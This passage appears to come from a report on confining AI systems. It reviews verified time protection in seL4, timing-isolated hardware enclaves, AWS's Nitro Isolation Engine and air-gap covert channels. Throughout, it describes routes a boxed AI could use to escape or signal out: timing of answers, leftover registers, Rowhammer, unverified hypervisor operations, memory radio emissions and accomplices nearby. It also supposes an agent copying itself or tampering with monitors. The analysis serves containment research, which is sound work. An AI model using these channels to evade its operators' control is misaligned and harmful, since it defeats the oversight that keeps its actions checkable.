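The table gives results for other channels, in thousandths of a bit per attempt. Random variation produces a small positive estimate even when nothing leaks, so the last column shows the highest estimate consistent with no leak.

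| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Arm, time between the receiver's turns | 1,400 | 210 | 237.2 |

The Intel second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues suspected the data prefetcher, and turning it off reduced the estimated leak to 6.4, still above the chance level of 4.1. The last row counts as a success because its estimate of 210 is below the chance level of 237.2, but a test this noisy could miss a leak of a fifth of a bit per attempt. Ge and colleagues note that sampled data can never prove that there is no leak.

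Time protection adds little overhead. On the Intel machine, switching partitions took about 30 microseconds instead of at most half a microsecond. Emptying every cache took 271 microseconds. In the full tests, with a turn of 10 milliseconds, the worst slowdown was 5.5 percent, and some programs ran faster because an attacking program could no longer displace their data. On the Arm machine, message passing was about 14 percent slower.

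None of this controls when the AI delivers its permitted answers, so the AI could encode a message in their timing. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray discuss the same problem for a component that encrypts secrets and publishes the result. Their solution is to release each output at a preset time, late enough for the slowest case. This would work for an AI too, but every answer would take as long as the slowest.

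### Proving time protection

A proof about timing seems hopeless at first, since nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how long each instruction takes in each state of the hardware. Heiser and colleagues argued that this knowledge is unnecessary. Suppose that the duration of a step is

duration = f(h)

where h is the state on which the duration depends, including the hidden state, and f is a fixed function about which the proof assumes nothing more. If h is the same whatever the AI did in its turn, then f(h) is the same too. It is therefore enough to prove that no trace of the AI remains in the state that affects the listener. That is a question about stored information, which the 2013 methods can handle. Clock readings come in only to check the padding.

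The argument holds only if the hardware lets the kernel divide or reset all hidden state that affects timing, and does so correctly. It also requires a long enough padding time, which a separate analysis has to supply.

Buckley and colleagues met the problem of open choices again when they turned the argument into a machine-checked proof. The order in which a processor accesses memory affects its caches, but manufacturers don't specify that order, so the team could not write it into the specification. Instead, they recorded a set of "touched addresses", a deliberate overestimate of the memory that might be used during a turn. Their proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within the set, as long as the sequence that occurs does not depend on another partition's secrets.

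Their theorem applies only to a kernel that satisfies a slightly stronger version of the 2013 property, keeps the touched addresses inside the running partition's share, and performs each switch correctly. In such a kernel, no secret reaches the hidden state that the next partition can observe. In 2023 they had not yet proved that seL4's code meets these conditions.

The work also changed the design. Ge and colleagues had loaded all shared kernel data at every switch to try to put it into a known cache state. Buckley and colleagues found that this is guaranteed to work only if the cache's rule for discarding data is known, and manufacturers generally do not publish it. They concluded that nearly all of the data could be divided between partitions. The remainder, a link to the next partition in the schedule, is always read in the same way. In their test on a modified RISC-V processor, separate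 kernels reduced a channel of 9.6 thousandths of a bit to the level expected from chance.

The 2023 theorem covers only partitions that are not allowed to communicate at all, and a one-way channel is hard to add. Suppose a news feed may send notices to an AI but must learn nothing from it. To deliver a notice, the kernel writes to the AI's memory, and the time this takes depends on the state of the AI's share of the cache. The feed can measure that time, so the AI could send it information by altering the cache.

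### A contract with hardware makers

The assumptions about hidden state amount to asking manufacturers for what researchers call a new hardware-software contract. The instruction set specifies what instructions compute, and the new contract would also guarantee that the kernel can divide or reset everything that affects timing, and can wait until an exact moment.

The x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested did not meet it. Sison reports that they lacked instructions to flush many components inside each core, and some of these components could not be turned off. The x86 processor could not flush its first-level cache without flushing all its other caches. None of the platforms had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time.

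Hardware built on the open RISC-V instruction set comes much closer. Buckley and colleagues describe an instruction, fence.t, that resets all the hidden state in a core and waits for a minimum time. It added 0.4 percent to the silicon and took no longer than flushing the first-level data cache. Sison describes a later platform, Cheshire, which also has a large cache with partitions of adjustable size that the kernel can flush one at a time.

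The proof of time protection for seL4 was still unfinished in 2026. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on carrying the touched-address result from an intermediate version of the kernel down to the C code. Sison's September 2026 talk, *Where are we with time protection?*, described a new approach to this step that had removed the main cause of damage to the existing proofs. The padding also depends on work in progress. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, were still establishing how long individual instructions can take, which they need to know to calculate the kernel's longest possible delay. Proofs for seL4 on several cores are also unfinished, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

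### Hardware that nobody has documented

When a model omits a channel, the usual response is to add it and prove the theorem again. Gerwin Klein, one of the leaders of the seL4 proofs, discussed this approach in a June 2021 mailing-list message, to which Gernot Heiser (2021) replied. Klein wrote that a more detailed model works for some things, and that his team had once found a register missing from one of its models. But he thought adding detail was "not really feasible" when the manufacturer provides no documentation or the hardware misbehaves.

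Time protection needs less detail, since the kernel can reset a component even if its developers don't know how the component works. Someone still has to know that the component exists and that the reset reaches it. Klein accepted that the method could not deal with completely undocumented registers. Researchers can search a processor systematically for such registers, but they cannot know that they have found them all.

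A more detailed model therefore closes only the gaps that somebody can describe. This is a serious limit for confining an AI, which could discover a channel by experiment without understanding the component behind it. Heiser proposed verifying the chip itself, by using the circuit description to show that every register either belongs to the documented state or is cleared by the reset instruction. He did not think this would be very hard, but normally only the manufacturer has that description, and the finished chip must match it.

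Checking every register would still leave timing channels through shared connections such as the memory bus, which hold no state for the kernel to reset. Until hardware can divide the capacity of these connections exactly between partitions, no other partition can safely run on any core while the AI runs.

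## Air-gapped machines as a hardware specification

The seL4 proofs stop at the processor because the kernel's developers can neither see all of its hidden state nor divide its shared connections. The processor's designers can do both. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, designed a small two-core processor and used the air gap as the specification. This specification, which they call strong timing isolation, requires programs that share the chip to behave, in every clock cycle, as if each ran on a separate machine, connected to the others only through a stated interface.

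They call the isolated programs enclaves, a term that usually refers to products such as Intel's SGX, which protects a program from the operating system around it. Lau (2026) extends the work in a doctoral thesis, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, and recounts how SGX's threat model left out timing side channels and how an attack called Foreshadow then extracted SGX's cryptographic keys.

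### The real system and the ideal system

The real system has two processor cores, a memory system and a circuit called the security monitor. Each enclave runs on one core and owns certain regions of memory, and the monitor blocks its requests to any other region. An enclave can also lock a device, such as a serial port, or a "mailbox", which is memory it shares with one other enclave. It keeps each lock until it stops running, so two enclaves never use a mailbox at the same time.

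The ideal system gives every running enclave its own machine, with no connections between machines. One function passes each machine the inputs from the devices it has locked, and a second function merges the machines' outputs. The merging function has to follow rules, since it could otherwise become a channel itself. For example, any output on the serial port must come from the enclave that holds the port's lock.

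The outside observer sees what the chip sends to its devices in each clock cycle, and what the devices send back. An answer that comes one cycle late therefore counts as a different observation, whereas the 1982 definition of noninterference had no clock.

The observer does not see inside the chip, and Lau and colleagues do not count it as a violation if an enclave obtains a secret it cannot send out. This weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the theorem covers every program. If an enclave with a serial port could obtain information about its neighbour, some program would output it through the port, and the observer would see the difference.

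### The theorem

Let M be the real chip, let Π be a set of separate machines, and let E be the environment, meaning everything outside the chip. The theorem has the form:

there is a Π such that, for every E, trace(M, E) = trace(Π, E)

where a trace is the complete record of outputs, cycle by cycle. E can be any fixed rule that works out the next input from all the outputs so far. This includes an accomplice who watches what an AI sends and adapts to it.

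In Π, the second machine's outputs depend only on its own initial memory and inputs. The real chip produces the same trace, so this also holds for two enclaves on the chip. An AI in one enclave can still send a message to someone outside who passes it to the other enclave, as it could from a separate computer.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. Suppose an AI could send a 1 by delaying its neighbour by one cycle. If the prover could choose Π after learning the bit, a slow neighbour would match the chip when the bit is 1 and a fast one when it is 0, so the comparison would not reveal the leak. Lau explains that the prover must therefore choose Π before the secrets are fixed. No single Π can then match both cases, because the neighbour's machine has no access to the bit. This order deals with the problem of open choices that the seL4 team met.

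A small example in the 2024 paper shows how the specification handles time. A machine runs up to three jobs at once, each of which needs two processing units, and the jobs share one output port. Jobs could affect one another by competing for a unit, by finishing in the same cycle, or through a stored result that one job computed and another reuses. In the ideal system each job has a machine to itself. If s is its starting state and δ is the rule that advances the machine by one cycle, the job finishes after

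t = min{n : δⁿ(s) is a finished state}

cycles, and no other job appears in the formula. A real machine can satisfy this by giving each job its own units and a fixed turn at the port. If the first job's turns come at cycles 0, 3, 6 and 9, a result that is ready at cycle 7 leaves at cycle 9, even if the port is idle at cycle 8.

### Switching programs

A core runs one enclave after another, and each may leave traces in the caches and branch predictors. At each switch, the ideal system discards the old machine and starts a new one. The specification lists what survives: the old enclave's memory regions, the core's registers and the request for the next enclave. The new machine starts with those registers, the new enclave's memory regions and a count of the clock cycles so far. Cache contents and branch history are not on the list, so they are lost with the old machine, and the real chip must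 behave as if it had lost them too.

A new enclave can start only when no running enclave holds a region it needs, so having to wait reveals something about which enclaves are running and for how long. Lau and colleagues explicitly state that this leak is permitted.

### Channels that nobody has discovered

Critics often complain that security proofs cover only known channels, and the history of processors supports them. After each published attack, manufacturers defended the component it had used, and the next attack used another. A specification that lists forbidden channels would fail in the same way. Lau and colleagues instead used an allowlist, which names everything that may cross the boundary and forbids the rest.

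The method works because the proof compares the ideal system with the circuit description itself, including every register. Suppose the designers add a buffer without noticing that an AI could use it to slow down the other core. The other core's ideal machine does not contain the AI, so it cannot reproduce a delay that depends on the AI. The traces therefore differ and the proof fails, which alerts the designers even if they have never heard of such a channel. In the 2013 seL4 proof, by contrast, a leak through registers missing from the hardware model could go unnoticed.

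Lau and colleagues give an example of a fault that the specification rules out. Clearing a cache line by line is slow, so a designer might instead label each line with a counter's current value, add one to the counter at every switch, and treat lines with an old label as empty. But the counter eventually overflows. An eight-bit counter returns to the same value after 256 switches, and any lines left from that earlier point count as valid again. Tests might never run long enough to show this. The designer could fix this by clearing all the labels before the counter overflows, but that makes some switches slower than others. The number of past switches would then have to go on the list of permitted information, where a reader could see it and object.

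In the second part of Lau's thesis, a proof exposed a leak that people had missed. This part concerns Granite, a method for proving that a processor's timing depends only on listed events, such as the addresses a program uses. Lau could complete the proof for one processor only after listing writes to certain registers that control interrupts. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address in one of these registers, so that register's value affects what the processor does next. Earlier work on verified software for the same instruction set had not accounted for this.

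This is a strong answer to the complaint, but only for what the circuit description contains. The description leaves out main memory, which Lau and colleagues modeled separately. The proof could therefore miss a channel inside a real memory chip, or a difference between the description and the manufactured processor. Klein's objection about undocumented hardware also still holds for anyone without the description, including anyone who buys an ordinary processor.

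### How the proof works

Ordinary processors do not satisfy the theorem, so the team had to build one that does. They adapted two techniques from MI6, an earlier research processor. The first is to partition the resources that enclaves would otherwise compete for. Each enclave has its own memory regions, and each core has its own queues. The two cores take fixed turns at the memory port, and an unused turn does not pass to the other core, so each core has a fixed share of the port's capacity.

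The second technique is purging. When an enclave stops, its core finishes the instructions in progress, and both the core and its part of the memory system return to a state equivalent to that of a new machine. Some old data may remain, for example in an empty queue, if the proof shows that no later program can detect it.

The proof does not show that the processor computes correctly. The team built the ideal machine for one core by taking the real design and removing the parts that serve only the other core. For parts that serve both, they proved that the other core's activity has no effect. The ideal machine therefore has the same timing as the real core and the same arithmetic mistakes, if any. Lau notes that even a chip that never does anything would pass, because it leaks no secrets. Leaving out correctness makes the proof easier to maintain. Adding a better branch predictor took about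 a day and required no change to the main proof, while adding caches took three to four weeks.

As with the unwinding theorem, the proof is by induction. The team defined a relation between states of the real and ideal systems and showed that one clock cycle preserves it. They checked this step with Z3, an SMT solver, which automatically decides whether a logical formula can be true. Most queries took under a second. They then used Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the single-cycle result is enough for any number of cycles. The result therefore relies on both Z3 and Coq. It also relies on an unverified translation between two versions of Kôika, the language in which the team described the processor. A verified compiler turns Kôika into circuits.

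The table gives sizes in lines of code, with the combined running time of Coq and Z3.

| Design | Processor | Specification | Proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cores | 2,410 | 280 | 13,050 | 16 minutes |
| With branch predictor | 2,750 | 280 | 13,050 | 19 minutes |
| With caches | 2,850 | 280 | 17,750 | 29 minutes |

The specification is the same 280 lines in every case. A reader can learn what the theorem guarantees from those lines without studying the processor.

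The paper reports no figures for chip area or lost speed, but a related project gives a rough idea of the overhead. *Citadel* (Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-core processor, built on a reprogrammable chip, that runs Linux alongside enclaves. Its cores are more advanced and can execute instructions out of order. A cryptographic library, a small Python runtime and a machine-learning program all ran with less than 5 percent overhead.

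However, Citadel's guarantee is weaker because its enclaves share memory with the untrusted operating system, which can observe the pattern of their accesses. An AI could use that pattern to send a message. Lau and colleagues allow no memory sharing while enclaves run, so each enclave needs its own copy of any common library. To their knowledge, theirs was the first machine-checked proof of strong isolation for an enclave system.

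### What the theorem would give someone containing an AI

Like noninterference, the theorem covers programs that leak information deliberately as well as those that leak it unintentionally. An AI on one core and an accomplice on the other could run at the same time with no channel between them through the caches, the memory port or speculative execution. Ge and colleagues had to assume that only one party's programs ran at a time.

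The prototype's list of permitted flows is less suitable for an AI, because Lau and colleagues wrote it for programs that protect their own secrets. An enclave is supposed to clear its registers before it stops, but an AI could leave a message in them for the next enclave. It could also encode a message in how long it runs, since it decides when to stop and the next enclave can read the cycle count. On some designs, the length of a purge would also carry a signal, as an unpadded cache flush would in seL4.

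Containing an AI would involve fewer requirements. The system would have to clear its registers, end each turn at a fixed time, and make every purge last as long as the slowest one. Lau and colleagues consider a time limit straightforward to add, but they warn that padding every purge might slow the system too much. Their theorem also excludes availability, and in the prototype a malicious enclave can run for ever. An AI that did this would not have escaped, but its operator could not rely on the verified mechanism to stop it.

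The theorem also does not cover timing that a remote party can measure. It limits an attacker on the same chip to what an attacker on another computer could learn, which includes the timing of replies. Drean and colleagues compare the rates for attacks on unwilling victims. NetSpectre, a remote attack, extracts 15 bits per hour, while attacks through a shared cache can exceed a megabyte per second. Extracting a 512-bit key would take about 34 hours with NetSpectre and less than a millisecond through a shared cache at that speed. An AI that chooses when to reply could signal much faster than NetSpectre does.

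The theorem places no limit on what a program sends through its permitted interface, so a gate would still have to check the AI's answers. Granite could help prove that the gate takes the same time whatever the AI's text contains, with that text treated as the secret. Lau has proved a result of this kind for an encryption program, but has not yet connected Granite to the isolation proof.

The model leaves out physical side channels, such as power use, temperature and radio emissions. It also leaves out Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to one part of a memory chip changes bits in a neighbouring part. Drean and colleagues exclude Rowhammer explicitly, and in the memory model of Lau and colleagues a value changes only when something writes to it. An AI could try Rowhammer without physical access to the machine, because ordinary programs can cause it.

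### The distance to AI accelerators

Nobody has applied this method to the accelerators, such as graphics processors, that run large AI models. Lau describes the verified designs as embedded-class processors, the kind found in small devices. They start instructions in program order, have a simple memory system and use a single clock. The team tested the 2024 prototype in simulation. Lau lists accelerators, larger memory systems and machines that combine different kinds of processor as future work. He expects the main difficulty to be writing specifications for their parts.

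Some of that distance may be easier to cover than it looks. Because the proof doesn't cover correctness, complicated arithmetic inside an accelerator matters little as long as one enclave has the unit to itself and a purge resets it. Lau expects the extension to out-of-order processors to consist mainly of proving the purge, which could be simple if the designers accept a slow one. The shared parts look harder, because a large model is usually spread over many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Every link and memory controller that the model shares with another program would need fixed turns or separate capacity. Fixed turns would slow a large model significantly, since its speed often depends on how fast data can move.

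An operator could avoid most of this by giving the AI accelerators that no other program uses. The theorem would then be unnecessary for those chips, because the AI would already be on separate machines. The theorem would be more useful for the smaller computers around the model, where a gate may share a processor with code that the AI has written.

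## The Nitro Isolation Engine: proved isolation in a public cloud

Lau and colleagues' processor is a research prototype, but since June 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered customers rental machines whose isolation is supported partly by a machine-checked proof.

AWS's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) rents out virtual machines. Those of different customers, or tenants, can share a physical server, and a hypervisor keeps them apart. In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that takes over this isolation work from the hypervisor. It runs on every EC2 machine with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) reports that Meta will deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for AI agents, and recommends the engine's verified boundary to teams deciding where to run untrusted agent code.

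### Splitting the hypervisor

AWS had not designed its existing hypervisor, the Nitro Hypervisor, for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, which made a proof much harder. The engineers therefore put the code that enforces isolation into a separate program. They wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose rules prevent many memory errors.

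The engine is a separation kernel, Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal component that divides a system into isolated compartments and leaves all other decisions to other software. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory to give it and when to run it. But it no longer has direct access to virtual machines and must go through the engine for any operation that involves their state. AWS vice-president Ali Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine mediates all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices.

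Much of this control comes from one set of address-translation tables. A virtual machine's operating system translates the addresses its programs use into what it treats as physical addresses, and the processor then translates those into real ones. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), AWS's announcement to researchers, the engine controls the tables for this second translation. If a page of memory appears only in its owner's table, no other virtual machine has an address for it. The engine also erases memory before another virtual machine can reuse it.

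### What Amazon proved

The proof establishes functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. Like the seL4 proof, it uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof).

For functional correctness, each operation has a contract with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The proof shows that:

for every state s in which P holds, the operation terminates, and Q holds in the resulting state s′

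For example, a virtual machine can call the engine to switch on one of its virtual processors. If a virtual processor makes this call to switch itself on, the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. The contracts also rule out crashes and memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, because an operation with such a fault would not reliably reach the required state.

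To prove a contract, the team works backwards from Q to the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code guarantees Q. It then proves that P implies this condition. For example, if the code adds two eight-bit numbers x and y, the weakest precondition includes x + y ≤ 255, because a larger sum would overflow.

The team wrote the contracts in separation logic, where P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying P and the other R. If {P} C {Q} means that the code C fulfils the contract, the logic's central rule is:

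if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The rule lets an engineer describe only the memory that an operation uses and conclude that the rest stays as it was.

Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other one unchanged. If an operation on machine j takes the system from s to s′, then:

private(i, s′) = private(i, s), for every machine i ≠ j

Confidentiality is a form of noninterference. Write s ~ t when an observer cannot tell the states s and t apart. The condition on a single step is:

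if s ~ t, and the step releases the same permitted information in both cases, then s′ ~ t′

Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Both public registers hold 0, but the private register holds 0 in one machine and 1 in the other. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. If a program then writes 1 to the public register whenever the private one holds 1, the public registers differ and the observer learns the private value.

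How much this guarantees depends on what the observer can see and which flows the specification permits. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues call their definition of the observer "expansive" but do not list the permitted flows.

The team proved confidentiality for a high-level model that treats each request to the engine as a single step, then used refinement to connect the model to the contracts. As the seL4 team found, a system can refine its specification and still leak a secret through a choice that the specification leaves open. Amazon Science does not explain how the engine's proof prevents this. Treating each request as a single step also needs justification on a chip with 192 cores, where several requests may be in progress at once. Mulligan reports that the team used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the engine's locks work correctly.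 Amazon Science leaves the wider question of concurrent code to a later post.

The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in June 2026. These figures are a poor measure of how much of the engine the proof covers. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article about the proof assistant, explains that much of the total is specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties. A laptop could check an earlier version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour.

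### Which operations the proof covers

Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations". Later statements are narrower. At the June launch, Saidi wrote that the verification covered the requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues give a more detailed list:

| Part of the engine | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core requests for managing virtual machines | Verified |
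| Power management, such as switching on virtual processors | Verified |
| Various utility requests | Verified |
| Handling of aborts, which the processor raises when a memory access fails | Partly verified |
| Management of devices connected through PCI, a standard for attaching hardware such as network cards | Planned |
| The virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to virtual machines | Planned |

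The list includes more than Saidi's sentence does, but it may only describe the same coverage in more detail, so it does not show that Amazon has verified anything more since the launch.

The gaps matter because each verified operation is guaranteed to preserve isolation only if the system was in a sound state beforehand. If a faulty unverified operation puts a page of one tenant's memory into another tenant's table, the contracts for later operations no longer apply. Saidi therefore limits the guarantee to "any sequence of events covered by the verification". An AI trying to escape would choose its own sequence of events and could concentrate on the unverified operations, which AWS has only tested. Amazon omits this limit on its launch page and promises "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines".

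Device management is an especially important gap for AI. An AI agent reaches a network or disk through devices, and a model may run on one, such as an accelerator. A device that can write directly to memory could also bypass the processor's tables unless the engine restricts it correctly.

### What the proof assumes

Saidi says the proof assumes, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers to an AWS white paper for details. On some processors, the seL4 proofs no longer rely on the compiler.

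The proof also depends on its models of the processor and the programming language. The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that omits some of the features hardest to reason about, and defined in Isabelle/HOL what each μRust instruction does. The team then generated runnable code from the specifications and used it in tests to look for differences between the models and the real system. These tests reduce the chance of a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

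The Nitro Hypervisor no longer has to be correct for the isolation theorem to hold. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could still make any request, but the engine would reject those that would break isolation, provided that the verification covered them. This is a significant gain because it removes the larger and more complicated program from the trusted base.

### Side channels

The properties that Amazon lists for the engine do not include timing. AWS deals with side channels through rules about which hardware tenants may share. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, part of an AWS white paper on the security of the whole Nitro System, sets out these rules. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) dates the white paper to 2022, three years before Amazon announced the engine.

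An ordinary EC2 virtual machine keeps its processor cores and memory for as long as it runs. No other customer uses those cores, so tenants do not share the first- and second-level caches inside them, except on the older A1 machine type, which shares the second-level cache. On cheaper "burstable" machines, two tenants may take turns on the same core, and the hypervisor clears the core's hidden state at each switch.

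These rules block most published attacks, because those attacks relied on sharing a core. Some sizes of virtual machine still share the third-level cache with other tenants, though a customer can work out which sizes fill a whole section of it. Tenants on the same server may also compete for access to memory. Ge and colleagues thought nobody could close this route to a willing sender on 2018 hardware. AWS wrote its rules to prevent side channels, rather than to stop an AI from deliberately signalling to a neighbour.

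An operator can keep other customers off the server by paying for a Dedicated Host, which runs only one customer's virtual machines. This protects against other customers without relying on a proof. The operator's own virtual machines, including any that filter the AI's output, would still share the server.

### Independent review

Nearly everything public about the engine comes from Amazon. Wilson's slides for a 2026 conference list four items under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims", but three are Amazon's own white papers and contract terms. The fourth is a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group, which assessed the design of the Nitro System's programming interfaces at one point in time and gave no assurance about later technical changes. The review therefore does not cover the engine, which Amazon announced two years later.

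A machine-checked proof should be unusually easy to review. An outsider with the proof files could rerun Isabelle/HOL and then concentrate on the definitions, assumptions and theorem statement. Amazon has published AutoCorrode, the library of proof tools it built for the project. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Fifth-Generation Graviton Processor with M9g Instances* (2026) reported in January that customers would get access to the engine's code and proofs. In June, Saidi still described third-party inspection as a plan. Without the code and proofs, customers have to rely on Amazon's account of what it proved.

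### Isolating a tenant and confining it

Even with complete coverage and no side channels, the theorem would protect tenants from one another but would not confine any of them. It restricts what one virtual machine can do to another, or learn about it, through the server they share. Confinement would also restrict what a virtual machine can do to everything else.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a Graviton5 virtual machine with an internet connection and a password for the company's AWS account. The agent could publish the company's files, attack a website, or rent more virtual machines and copy itself to them. The engine could still handle every request correctly, and no other tenant's private memory would leak or change.

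The theorem is still useful for the task Amazon designed it for. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers can give each agent its own virtual machine, and an agent that turns hostile should not be able to read the others' data. Wilson's slides on AI describe a similar aim, protecting users' data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the people who run the servers, but do not discuss restraining the model.

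An operator could confine an AI by putting it and a gate in separate virtual machines, with no network route except through the gate. The engine would stop the AI from altering the gate's memory. But forcing all traffic through the gate would depend on network settings, which the theorem does not cover.

AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, which are closer to a box. An enclave is a virtual machine with no permanent storage. It communicates over a local connection with the virtual machine that created it, which could serve as the gate. AWS says an enclave gets the same isolation as any other virtual machine on the server, but neither Saidi nor Chong and colleagues mention enclaves when describing what the proof covers.

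However, AWS designed enclaves to protect the program inside from the people outside. The parent cannot read the enclave's memory, so an operator who boxed an AI there would see only what the AI sent out. AWS also gives nobody a way to read an ordinary EC2 virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. To watch the AI's internal activity, an operator would have to run the monitoring software inside the AI's virtual machine, where the AI might tamper with it.

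Stopping the AI is easier than in the prototype of Lau and colleagues. Amazon's proof covers the requests that shut down a virtual machine and shows that they always finish, whatever is running inside it. But the Nitro Hypervisor, which nobody has verified, still has to make those requests.

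## Physical air gaps and the signals that cross them

Amazon's theorem is about the isolation of virtual machines that share a server. An operator can avoid sharing by giving the AI its own computer, with no connection to anything else. Lau and colleagues used this arrangement as the ideal their chip had to match. A real air gap needs its own justification, because it depends on the physical claim that no signal leaves the machine.

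The claim that no signal leaves the machine is easy to state and check for cables and radio links. An inspector can list the machine's ports and radios and confirm that nothing connects to them. The claim is much harder to state for a computer's physical emissions. Its circuits emit radio waves and magnetic fields, its fans and disks make noise, its lights blink, its processor warms the air, and its power supply draws a current that varies with the work, so the claim is literally false for any computer that is switched on.

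The software models behind the earlier proofs omit these effects. They treat writing to memory as changing only the memory's contents, but in a real machine it also causes a pulse of current, which radiates. Lau and colleagues could rule out undiscovered channels because they had a complete description of their circuit. Nobody has one for a room, so an operator has to rely mostly on measurement.

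### Experiments across the gap

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has led many of the published experiments. The researchers put software on a computer with no network connection, and the software varies a physical effect in a pattern that a receiver can decode. *Mind The Gap* (2024) cites several of his group's *covert channels*, including ones that use fans, hard drives, keyboard lights, router lights and power lines.

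*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) sent data through radio emissions from a computer's memory, *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) through sound from a screen, and *SmartAttack* (2025) through ultrasound picked up by a smartwatch. The newest experiment, *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), sent data by controlling the power state of USB devices. The table also includes results from *MAGNETO* (2018), which used magnetic fields, and *LED-it-GO* (2017), which used a hard drive's activity light and compared earlier channels. The last two rows, from *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025), show signals sent into an air-gapped computer.

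| Signal | Distance | Bits per second | Needed inside | Needed at the other end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 40 cm | 1–8 per hour | Code that varies the processor's work | Adjacent computer with heat sensors | *LED-it-GO* |
| Magnetic field | Up to 12.5 cm | 0.2–5 | Code that varies the processor's work | Smartphone | *MAGNETO* |
| USB power | Attached phone, or line of sight | 0.2–1 | Code with administrator rights | Phone, observer or camera | Choi and colleagues |
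| Sound from speakers | About 15 m | Under 100 | Code and a speaker | Microphone | *LED-it-GO* |
| Mains current | Along the wiring | 10 or 1,000 | Code that varies the processor's work | Current sensor on the power line | Choi and colleagues |
| Radio from memory | 7 m or 3 m | 100 or 1,000 | Code that uses memory | Antenna and radio receiver | Guri |
| Hard-drive light | Line of sight | 4,000 | Code that uses the disk | Camera or light sensor | *LED-it-GO* |
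| Radio, inward | 20 m | 1,000 | Code with low-level control of a small device | Radio transmitter | Staat and colleagues |
| Infrared, inward | 130 m | 100 | Code and a camera | Infrared source | Staat and colleagues |

Every attack in the table requires code already running inside the air gap and equipment outside it, usually nearby. Getting the code inside is a large part of the work for an ordinary attacker, but an operator who boxes an AI has already put the code there.

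How much an AI could do from inside an air-gapped computer depends on what it controls. An AI that only produces text has little control over how the computer uses memory, while one that writes and runs programs has much more. The operator can withhold the administrator rights that the USB channel needs, and the token systems described earlier would help. But the channel in *RAMBO* needs only memory activity, and no sandbox can deny a program all use of memory.

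The receiver is the harder condition for an AI to meet. The AI needs an accomplice or an infected phone nearby, with suitable equipment to pick up the signal and the code to read it. Some channels are also easy to notice. Choi and colleagues report that theirs can cause notifications on the computer, visible changes in charging, and interruptions to the device in use, so a sender may have to wait until nobody is watching.

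Signals sent into an air-gapped system matter because an accomplice could use them to answer or instruct an AI. Earlier methods needed a sensor, such as a microphone or camera. Staat and colleagues showed that the wiring of small embedded devices can itself pick up radio. They tested twelve commercial devices and two prototypes that had no radio, and all fourteen could receive signals. One ordinary development board received 1,000 bits per second without errors at 20 metres, and up to 100,000 in some conditions. These were microcontrollers rather than the servers that run large models. Even so, the result undermines the usual inspection, which lists only the parts designed to receive signals and therefore misses the circuit board.

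Side channels can leak information without any code inside the system to send it, as the review *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) notes. *Kraken* (2026) describes a way to extract a neural network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a graphics processor. Its main results come from measurements close to the chip; its analysis of a language model from further away is only exploratory. An air gap therefore has to protect the model from outsiders even if the AI never tries to send anything.

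### How much a channel can carry

Since some signal always leaves, a more useful claim is that it carries little information. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can get long messages through with as few errors as the receiver wants. Suppose the sender transmits r bits per second and each bit has an independent chance p of arriving flipped. Then the capacity is

C = r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

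H(p) is the share of the transmitted bits that the sender must use for error correction. It is 0 when no bits flip and 1 when half of them do, because the receiver then learns nothing about the message from the bits that arrive.

The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much data a channel can leak. At 10 centimetres, *MAGNETO* measured no errors on the magnetic channel at 0.2 bits per second, 20 percent at 1 bit per second and 30 percent at 5. The formula gives capacities of 0.2, 0.28 and 0.59 bits per second. With a good error-correcting code, the sender could therefore leak about three times as much data per second at the setting with 30 percent errors as at the setting with none.

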